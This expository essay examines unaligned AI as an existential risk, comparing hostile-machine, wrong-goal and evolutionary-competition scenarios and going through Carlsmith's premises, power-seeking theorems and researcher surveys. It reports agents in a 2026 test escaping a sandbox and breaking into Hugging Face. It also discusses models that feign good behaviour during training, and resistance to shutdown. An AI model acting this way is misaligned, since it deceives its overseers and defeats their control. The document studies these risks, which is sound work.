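# Unaligned artificial intelligence as an existential risk: killer robots, misaligned goals and evolutionary competition

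## The claim, the three pictures and the terms they need

Unaligned artificial intelligence is AI whose effective goals differ from what its makers or users intended. An effective goal is the outcome that a system's behaviour works towards, even if it differs from the written specification. Some writers use "misaligned" instead of "unaligned", and "alignment" is the match between effective and intended goals. Most misalignment is a nuisance. For example, a program that recommends news articles may maximise clicks when its owner wanted informed readers, and the owner loses some readers. But some philosophers and AI researchers claim that AI systems could become so capable that such a mismatch ends the human species or permanently takes away its future.

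Versions of this claim differ greatly in strength. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, lay out the best-known argument for it as numbered premises and conclude only that people could build AI systems that pose an existential threat. They decline to put a probability on it. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future, estimates the probability at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title as a forecast about any superhuman AI built with methods like today's. One such system that turned out harmless would prove their forecast wrong, lower Ord's estimate somewhat, and leave Vold and Harris's conclusion unchanged.

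### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford when he wrote the book, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the obvious form. A global collapse of civilisation would also qualify if humanity could never recover. So would a permanent dystopia, which Ord describes as a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value".

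An existential catastrophe is defined more by its permanence than by its death toll. A plague that killed most of humanity would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The EA Forum reference entry *Existential catastrophe* adds that humanity could survive indefinitely and still suffer an existential catastrophe, because it might never fulfil its potential.

The definition of "existential risk" is disputed. Vold and Harris found only one author who reserves the term for extinction; most use it more broadly, and some include suffering on an astronomical scale. They borrow two measures from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to separate existential risks from other global disasters: scope (how many people are affected, over how many generations) and severity (how badly they are affected). An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs would rank at the top of both, while a thinner ozone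 layer affects everyone but harms each person much less.

Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, raises the harder question of whether the definition should depend on how things actually turn out or on the prospects beforehand. Suppose that AI systems take control of the world from humans and, a thousand years later, happen to hand it back in good order. Judged by the outcome, this was not an existential catastrophe, but it probably was one judged by what anyone could reasonably have expected when the AI systems took control.

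The humans in that example are disempowered, meaning that they lose the ability to decide their own future, whether or not they die. Permanent disempowerment overlaps with existential catastrophe but is not the same thing. People who live in comfort under machines that decide everything have lost something large, but whether they have lost *most* of what humanity could have become depends on one's view of what humanity could have become. Ord's definition does not favour our own species in a way that would settle the question. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage in which he says that his focus on humanity should not exclude the value of other animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*.

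### Three pictures

Most people encounter the claim as one of three pictures, and an objection that refutes one may not apply to the others.

The picture of the hostile machine comes from film. In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence computer called Skynet becomes self-aware, sees all people as enemies, starts a nuclear war and builds armed robots to hunt the survivors. The story depends on a single system that turns on its makers almost at once, out of enmity. Vold and Harris complain that such films have misrepresented scholars' worries by dwelling on conscious machines that decide to destroy us.

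Real software has already appeared hostile. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it, and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord calls the system badly misaligned but says it was simulating a vengeful persona, not really trying to get vengeance on anyone. If he is right, the episode is weak evidence that machines have hostile motives, and better evidence that a company in a hurry will release a system whose behaviour it does not control.

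In the wrong-goal picture, a capable system pursues something its makers did not want and harms people as a side effect. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, from Bostrom's (2003) *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An AI aims to own as many paperclips as possible. With roughly human intelligence, it might collect them, earn money to buy them or start making them, according to Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*. A vastly more capable version would use up the resources people need to stay alive, and humanity would die. Nobody expects an engineer to build this. The example uses paperclips because, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, they carry no emotional weight, so the reader can see that the danger does not come from a wicked aim.

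This picture does not assume that the AI has any feelings about humans. It usually assumes that a single system has a decisive lead and rises quickly, since a slow rise would give people time to notice the error and correct it. Speed is not essential, however, because a slow system could lead to the same outcome if people failed to correct it or did not dare to switch it off.

In the third picture, the danger comes from evolutionary competition among many AI systems, none of which needs a motive or perhaps even a plan. Suppose a dozen companies sell companion chatbots. Each month every company tries out several versions, keeps the ones that hold users longest and builds the next versions from those. If lonely people talk for longer, the versions that spread will tend to be those that leave people lonely, even though no one at any company wanted that. The same process could act on AI systems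 that run firms, advise ministries and help design their own successors. The systems that spread may again be ones that do not serve us, and the whole of society would depend on them. This process is naturally slow, perhaps taking decades, although AI generations can be much shorter than biological ones.

Vold and Harris also use Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's division of AI risks into accidents, structural risks and misuse. The paperclip maximizer is an accident because it behaves in ways nobody intended. The chatbots are closer to a structural risk, in which a technology changes its surroundings in a dangerous way even though each product does roughly what its seller wanted. A dictator who commands an obedient army of drones is misusing AI. The drones may be what arms-control diplomats call killer robots, weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, but they are aligned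 with their owner.

### Selection and equilibrium

The population picture borrows its mechanism from Darwin. Natural selection operates wherever three conditions hold:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ from one another.
- **Heredity:** successors resemble what they came from.
- **Differences in reproduction:** some members leave more successors than others *because of* the traits in which they differ.

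The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions in 1970 without tying them to any particular mechanism of inheritance, so they can hold without genes. For AI systems, "successors" can mean copies, later versions or the computing power allocated to a type. A type's fitness is the rate at which it leaves successors, and a lineage is a family of systems that share inherited traits.

A small advantage in replication can make a rare lineage dominant. Suppose lineage A starts with 1% of all running copies and lineage B has the rest. If each copy of A leaves 1.2 successors per round for every one left by a copy of B, the ratio of A to B after *t* rounds is (1/99) × 1.2^*t*. A has about 49% of the population after 25 rounds and about 99% after 50. The calculation is the same whether A's advantage comes from giving better medical advice or from being harder to uninstall.

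The three conditions also do not specify who or what does the selecting. Ord recounts that about 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent began to replant the seeds of their best plants, which over time gave them crops with larger seeds and better yields. Those farmers used evolution for their own ends by deciding which plants would have descendants, but weeds in the same fields evolved by a criterion that no farmer chose.

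An equilibrium is a state in which selection or competition settles, and the word has two technical senses. In game theory it means a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test a product thoroughly or rush it out. Each gets 3 if both test and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, that developer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer does better by rushing whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both rush and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had tested.

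The evolutionary sense does not require anyone to choose. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the main version in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly the whole population follows it, a rare mutant strategy cannot spread. If E(S, T) is the payoff to strategy S when it meets strategy T, then S is stable against a mutant T when E(S, S) > E(T, S), or when those two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T). Rushing is stable because a rare careful type among rushers gets 0 while the rushers get 1. Similarly, a tree that outgrows its neighbours takes their light, so taller types spread until the whole stand puts much more growth into trunks but gets no more sun than a low stand would.

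Neither definition specifies whether the result is good for anyone, so pessimists and optimists about AI can both appeal to them. A pessimist expects competition to favour systems that gather resources for their own kind and stop using any to support humans. An optimist points out that peace and trade can also be equilibria, when each side could lose more from a fight than it could win. They disagree mostly about the payoffs, especially about what humans would still have that AI systems need. Even if an equilibrium exists, the world may never reach it, or may reach it only after the damage is done.

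### From Butler to the present

Both positions appear in the first well-known text on the subject, *Darwin Among the Machines*. A newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed it in June 1863 as a letter signed "Cellarius", the pseudonym of Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler proposed that human use does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, because people build more of the useful ones and improve on them. He concluded that we are creating our own successors, and that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought we would probably be better off that way, because machines would need us to build, feed and repair them and would therefore treat us kindly.

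Butler himself saw the weak point, which is that the dependence lasts only until machines can reproduce without us. By the end of the letter he demands "war to the death" against every machine, and he adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. Much of the letter is a joke, but its argument contains nearly all of the population picture. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of these ideas, finds a hint of the analogy between biological and technological evolution in the botanist Asa Gray in 1860, and at least three authors over the next twenty years who wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve.

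Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, took up Butler's idea. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines are possible, and said they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Scholars still argue about how much irony Turing intended. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect rapid progress. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

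Butler and Turing had said little about why a machine would resist us. Omohundro (2008) gave a reason that requires no hostility, using a chess-playing robot as his example. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) later summarized the argument. A robot that is turned off cannot play chess, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off. Omohundro had presented the idea at a conference just after the roboticist Ron Arkin spoke on the ethics of military robots. Arkin had remarked that some listeners might be wishing for a talk about chess machines, and in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) Omohundro replied that even those could do harm. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the reasoning at book length, including instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals lead to many of the same subgoals.

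Ord's *The Precipice* puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from "unaligned artificial intelligence", 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet. These are personal judgements, and Ord says each could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. It is unclear which failures the AI figure includes. Ord said in a 2024 talk that the book concentrated on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a powerful agent pursues the wrong goal, so the figure should not be read as an estimate of the risk from slow competition among many systems. In the same talk he judged that language models had had mixed effects on the risk, that racing between companies had made it worse and that government attention had helped, but he gave no new figure.

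The worry became publicly respectable on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. The statement is a one-sentence call for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics suspected the companies of advertising the power of their own products, and some, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objected to the emphasis on AI as an agent. The statement doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so we can't tell from the signatures which picture the signatories had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, defend the wrong-goal picture in their book, and they want governments to stop the development of superhuman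 AI altogether.

The technology has changed since these arguments were first made. In 2021 Vold and Harris wrote that AI remained limited to particular domains. By 2024 Ord was describing general language models, but he noted that they were not inherently agents, so the scenario in his book did not directly apply to them. He expected that people would manage to turn them into agents, and people have since done so. Between May and July 2026 OpenAI tested AI agents inside an isolated software environment. Some of the agents found unexpected ways to communicate, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI understood what had happened only afterwards. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, still called the risk from existing models low. But he put the chance that AI systems kill all humans within ten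 years at more than 10%, and said that his company had no solution yet for aligning a superintelligent system.

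## From misaligned goals to human extinction, step by step

The wrong-goal picture rests on a chain of claims, and most people who reject its conclusion have one particular link in mind. The chain runs as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that are very capable and that pursue goals.
2. The goals of some of these systems will differ from what people intended.
3. Most such goals will give a system reason to gain and keep power.
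4. People will fail to correct these systems in time.
5. Humanity will therefore die out or permanently lose control of its future.

Vold and Harris begin their version of the argument with one AI that has a decisive strategic advantage over every other intelligence. Joseph Carlsmith does not assume this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He allows for gradual progress and for many systems whose failures add up, so someone who doubts that machine intelligence will make a sudden leap can still accept his argument. He also assigns a probability to each step.

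### Capable systems that pursue goals

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what would follow from gaining power over people. Even an unbeatable chess program does not fit this description, because it plans only chess moves and its skill gives it no power over people.

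Human ability is probably not the highest possible. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, and a brain, unlike a computer, has to fit inside a skull. These comparisons are crude, but they make it hard to believe that evolution reached the limit. There is also a financial incentive to build systems that pursue goals, because a system that can plan and finish a whole project is worth more than one that waits for instructions at every step.

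Sceptics answer that collections of specialised tools might do the same work without any one system that plans and understands its situation. Carlsmith takes this seriously, and says he is wary of his own intuition that a given task "of course" requires planning. Events have since weakened the objection, because developers evidently build agents when they can. In 2026 some users began setting up AI agents to research markets, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

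Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, raised a subtler doubt in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case*. "Goal-directed" systems range from an agent that ranks all possible futures and steers towards the best one it can reach to something like a conscientious clerk, who finishes the task in hand, follows rules of thumb and has no preferences about the distant future. Economic pressure favours systems that get things done, but Grace sees no clear reason why it would push them all the way to the first type. Agents that negotiate contracts don't settle the question, because a clerk could do that too. The argument's later premises are much more worrying for the first type than for the second.

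Older versions of the argument reach very capable systems through Good's intelligence explosion, which is also open to doubt. Vold and Harris mention Yoshua Bengio's speculation that any intelligence may hit a "wall of complexity" because problems get exponentially harder. They also cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who lists ways the process could stall. For example, a system might lack the resources to upgrade itself, or the drawbacks of improvements might outweigh the benefits. These doubts are mostly about speed. They weaken the fourth premise, since slow progress gives people longer to notice a fault, but they do little to weaken the first.

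### Goals that nobody intended

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. An intelligent machine would therefore not necessarily act on what is good, even if it understood what that was. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. If its programmers make it more intelligent, it will get better at losing. It won't come to see that it ought to win or reduce poverty, even after it has learned what humans mean by "ought".

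In their 2022 paper *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the wider argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They grant that skill at finding means to an end is compatible with any end. But a machine that outdoes us at everything would need general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and drop the foolish ones. The usual reply is that a machine could be very good at this reflection and still keep its goals, because it would judge any proposed change by the goals it already had. Carlsmith adds, in effect, that the record of atrocities by intelligent humans is "not comforting" on this point. The reply seems good enough to save the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Chalmers has pointed out that intelligence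 and good goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. Showing that a highly intelligent AI is likely to have bad goals therefore requires an account of how AI systems acquire their goals.

A modern AI model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by having it produce outputs, scoring them, and adjusting the numbers slightly in whatever direction raises the score, over and over, an enormous number of times. They do not write its goals into it. Carlsmith expects two kinds of trouble from this process, which he calls problems with proxies and problems with search.

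Suppose a company trains an assistant to resolve complaints and scores it by customer ratings. Ratings are a proxy for what the company wants, and flattery can raise them without resolving anything. Even if ratings were a perfect measure, many different networks could earn high ones in training. One might aim to solve the customer's problem. Another might aim to end conversations quickly, which happened to please customers during training. A third might have an unrelated aim, detect that it is in training, and behave well so that the company will release it. Training shapes the network according to its score, and all three score the same, so the score can't favor the first over the others. The third case requires a model that can tell whether it is in training or in use, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this awareness as a separate precondition of the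 argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most copies of their genes, but it did not make them want to leave copies. They came to want sweet food and sex, because in their surroundings these wants led to surviving children. Later generations invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy the same wants without helping people pass on their genes. In the same way, they argue, developers who train a model to be helpful will get a model with strange wants that led to helpful behaviour during training. Once the model is powerful enough to have new options, it will satisfy those wants in ways that have nothing to do with us. They think it extremely unlikely that the wants would match human values.

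The analogy with evolution has a serious weakness. Evolution had no foresight and could shape a brain only through the genes that build it. Developers can choose the training material, adjust the network directly, test it and start again. Carlsmith similarly argues that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces advanced AI. A child's learning may be a better comparison, and children often do come to care about what their parents tried to teach them. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that developers still select for behaviour and cannot tell from a network's numbers what goal it has. Carlsmith still calls the comparison with evolution "somewhat sobering". Human evolution does show that a selection process can produce a general intelligence with the wrong goal, because this has happened once. But one case, under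 a process so different from training, is weak evidence for a forecast of near-certain death.

In this analogy, evolution stands for the training procedure and a human stands for a single trained model. This differs from the population picture, in which AI systems themselves evolve. Either could be true without the other. A single model, trained once and never copied, could end up with a goal its makers did not intend. And even if developers could install any goal they liked, competition might still reward those who installed ruthless ones.

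Grace questions how much a mismatch between an AI's goals and human values would matter. Image generators learn to draw human faces although nobody can write down exactly what one looks like, and the faces still look human despite small errors. Perhaps models will learn human values equally well, and "slightly wrong" will be good enough. Defenders of the argument answer that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a powerful planner looks for the outcome that scores highest by its own goal, and small errors in the goal matter most at such extremes. For example, an assistant that slightly overvalues high customer ratings is harmless until it can pressure customers into giving them. This answer assumes an agent that pursues its goal relentlessly. If Grace is right that useful systems can instead resemble clerks, they will also be much less likely to push their slightly wrong goals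 to extremes.

### Why most goals make power useful

The argument depends most on instrumental convergence, the idea that most agents would share certain subgoals. Bostrom's list of these subgoals includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro had earlier described similar "drives", tendencies that will appear "unless explicitly counteracted". This qualification leaves room for engineers to counteract them.

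Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to stay switched on, and a system can have a similar reason to acquire resources. One that is supposed to cure a disease can do more with a larger laboratory, even if it does not value laboratories for their own sake. It comes into conflict with people because they also use resources and can switch it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. A capable agent with a conflicting goal would try to evade people's efforts to contain it, while contamination is just hard to clean up.

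Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks this is a projection of human nature onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire, they say, because they descend from social primates that competed for rank. Machines have no such ancestry, so they will lack the desire unless someone builds it in. This is right about film robots, but it mostly fails as a criticism of Bostrom, because instrumental convergence does not require a desire to dominate, just as a person can want a salary without loving money. LeCun also expects engineers to build safeguards into a machine's objectives. That is a better objection, but it concerns the second premise, because it assumes that developers can reliably give a system the objectives they choose.

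In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) test mathematically whether power-seeking follows from the structure of an agent's situation or only from our habit of seeing machines as people. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which the world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads it (perhaps with some randomness) to another state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

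They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. For a state *s*, it is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over reward functions *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent had no choice about where it started, and the factor in front turns a total into an average per step. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent gets whatever reward is there, so POWER is 1/2. If it can stay put or move to one other state and stay there, it takes the better of two random numbers, so POWER is 2/3. With *n* such places to choose from, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1).

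The central theorem generalises a counting argument about optimal agents. Suppose an agent can end up in four places, one of which is "switched off", and cares only about its average reward in the long run. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these places in 24 orders. In six of them, "switched off" gets the highest reward, and the agent does best to let people switch it off. In the other 18, it does best to avoid this. With a thousand other places to go, being switched off would be best in only 1 case in 1,001. According to the theorem, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set plus at least one more outcome, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, an optimal player would avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, even though most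 of these look nothing like the game's real score.

So the theorem proves that, in a certain class of environments, staying operational and keeping options open is the best course for most possible goals. This is a real answer to the charge that power-seeking is nothing but a projection. But there are several things it doesn't prove:

- It covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues concede that real tasks are rarely like this and that trained systems are rarely optimal, although they expect their main conclusions to carry over.
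- "Most" refers to a count in which every shuffling of the rewards has equal weight. Developers do not draw goals out of a hat. They try to choose good ones, and the count contains no information about how often they fail.
- The definition of power says nothing of other people. An agent can keep its own options open without reducing anyone else's, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. That optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is their conjecture.
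- Nothing in the proof shows that training produces an agent that pursues the reward, or pursues any fixed goal at all.

In 2022, Turner and his co-author Prasad Tadepalli eased the first restriction by extending the result to many decision procedures that are not optimal. The other gaps are harder to close with more mathematics because they concern what developers build.

Philosophers have examined these gaps. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), supposes that an agent's desires are random and works out what it would probably choose. He finds some tendency to preserve its desires and to prefer choices that leave more choices for later, but not the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, and he thinks these results give only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. David Thorstad is similarly sceptical of the power-seeking theorems. An agent may also find something useful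 without seeking it. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans, but few of them rob banks, because robbery is risky and most plans go well enough without it. Likewise, an AI with a modest goal that it can finish in a few days has little reason to fight humanity. But risk restrains an agent only while someone can catch it, and catching it becomes harder as it becomes more capable. The premise is therefore most convincing for highly capable systems with ambitious, long-term goals, and fairly weak for the rest.

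### Whether anyone corrects the systems in time

New technologies often fail and people fix them, and Carlsmith expects the same to happen with AI. A system might steal money or seize control of some infrastructure. Regulators would then intervene, companies would withdraw products and governments might sign agreements. He notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, probably by more than was wise, and that humanity has so far refrained from cloning people. So even a series of harmful failures need not end in catastrophe.

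He sees several ways correction could break down. If AI systems automate much of AI research, progress could be too fast for people to learn from mistakes. A safe method might also make a system more expensive or less capable, a drawback researchers call an alignment tax, and careful developers would then fall behind careless ones. Worst of all, a misaligned system might have reason to behave well for a long time after its release, as long as an open attempt to gain power was likely to fail. People would then be learning only from the failures of less dangerous systems.

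The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest case for optimism about this step in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, arguing that even a very capable system controls a power grid only if someone connects it to the grid. Organisations hand over control slowly, after a system has proved itself where errors do little harm. They argue that a machine that took its instructions as literally as the paperclip maximizer would fail at some minor task long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and they want developers and users to rely on audits, monitoring and limits on access, which can work even when a system's goals are wrong.

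This is a strong argument against the scenario of a careless machine that nobody tested. It is weaker against a system that recognises a test and passes it on purpose, since such a system would also have a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better evaluation can handle. This is an empirical question, and the break-in at Hugging Face supports both sides because people discovered it and tightened their controls, but only after the fact. Their expectation that people will hand over control slowly also looks weaker than it did. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war.

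Grace also doubts the argument because, if sound, it would seem to prove that large companies should already have wiped us out, since they are more capable than any individual and their goals do not match those of humanity. Carlsmith answers that a company consists of people, which limits it to roughly human abilities and exposes it to human values at every level. Employees can refuse, leak or resign. A company staffed entirely by AI systems would not have these limits, so our experience with ordinary companies is only partly reassuring.

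### From lost control to extinction

Even at this point, extinction is a further step. Carlsmith stops at disempowerment, which he argues would very probably be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and unintended, whether or not people died. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and to take them. They compare it to a strong chess program, which will beat a human player with moves the human can't predict. An AI might also attack humans because they could interfere with it or build a rival.

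The weak point of the stronger claim is its assumption that an AI would find killing everyone worth the effort. An AI that controlled vast resources could leave humans a small share and lose little by it. It might do so, for example, to trade with them or because training had left it with some concern for people. If it did, the outcome could still be an existential catastrophe, but not the one in the book's title.

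Some people also doubt that disempowerment would be bad, because sufficiently intelligent minds might converge on good values, or the AI systems that replace us might lead happy lives. Carlsmith gives both possibilities little weight. He allows that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be the right choice, and that some of them may deserve rights. But he wants humanity to make that choice knowingly, and in his scenario humanity loses power without choosing to.

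### Carlsmith's arithmetic

Carlsmith's own list has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. He splits the first step of the chain above into two premises: people will be able to build such systems, and they will have strong incentives to do so. He also adds a step between misaligned behaviour and disaster, in which the damage reaches a trillion dollars, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

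| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build capable, planning, strategically aware AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
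| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, is 0.0514, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Someone who is certain that such systems are coming and that companies want them would set the first two premises to 100%, which raises the product to 9.9% without any new pessimism about alignment. Most of the remaining disagreement concerns the third and fifth premises, which he put at 40% each. Yudkowsky and Soares would put nearly every premise close to certainty, and six premises at 99% each multiply to 94%.

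Carlsmith stresses that his estimates are unstable. Using low and high values that he still found defensible gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also cautions that his story is "a very specific way things could go", and that such stories usually turn out wrong. He adds that his judgement may have been influenced by the people he discusses the subject with, most of whom are worried about it.

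Others object to multiplying the probabilities of stages. In what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy, a writer divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability out of caution, and multiplies them into a small number. Ten stages at 80% each come to 11%, however likely the event really is. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and two premises each have a 90% chance of being true if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each premise alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 25%. But the chance that both are true is 41%, because if the first is true, alignment is probably hard, which raises the chance of the second to 82%.

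Carlsmith tried to answer this objection by restating his argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%. The shorter argument no longer requires strong incentives, so it covers every case that the longer one covers and some others, and its probability should be at least as high. It came out slightly lower, which shows that the second digit is meaningless. He also points out that his premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, such as systems that people deploy without strong incentives, so the product is strictly a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for this. On the other hand, a single guess at the final probability may hide how many things have to go wrong, and some outcomes do require many steps. The multiplication is best treated as a way to locate a disagreement, because a critic who thinks 5% is absurdly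 high can identify which premise has been given too high a probability.

### What AI researchers answer in surveys

The best-known alternative to such arithmetic is to ask many researchers for their overall judgement, as AI Impacts has done in a series of surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

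The newest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that the median on the same general question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and with 51% at or above 10%, a few different answers would have lowered the median. The mean suggests a modest rise in concern.

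These figures may not represent the field well. AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 addresses, and about 10% replied. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to build its list. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk from AI. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts replies that it asked about extinction-like outcomes in four ways in 2023 and got a median of 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. The exact wording therefore made little difference, but all four versions still presented extinction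 as a possibility to consider, which was Dietterich's complaint.

AI researchers seem less worried about existential risk when a survey question does not mention it. University College London surveyed more than 4,000 of them, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most did not have existential risk in mind. According to Portfolio, 3% named it as their main worry in answer to an open question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about something more likely. In that survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

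Estimates depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of the leading AI companies, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* (2026), a Czech press report, quotes estimates from two of them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, and called that absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees largely through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

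None of these figures directly tests Carlsmith's estimate. His covers one mechanism up to 2070, while the AI Impacts question has no date and includes every way AI could cause the outcome, including deliberate misuse. Nor has anyone shown that AI researchers are good at such forecasts. In the latest survey, the median date by which respondents saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042. When respondents were asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the median was 2098. Since a change of wording can move the date by 56 years, the difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

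## What AI systems have done that bears on the argument

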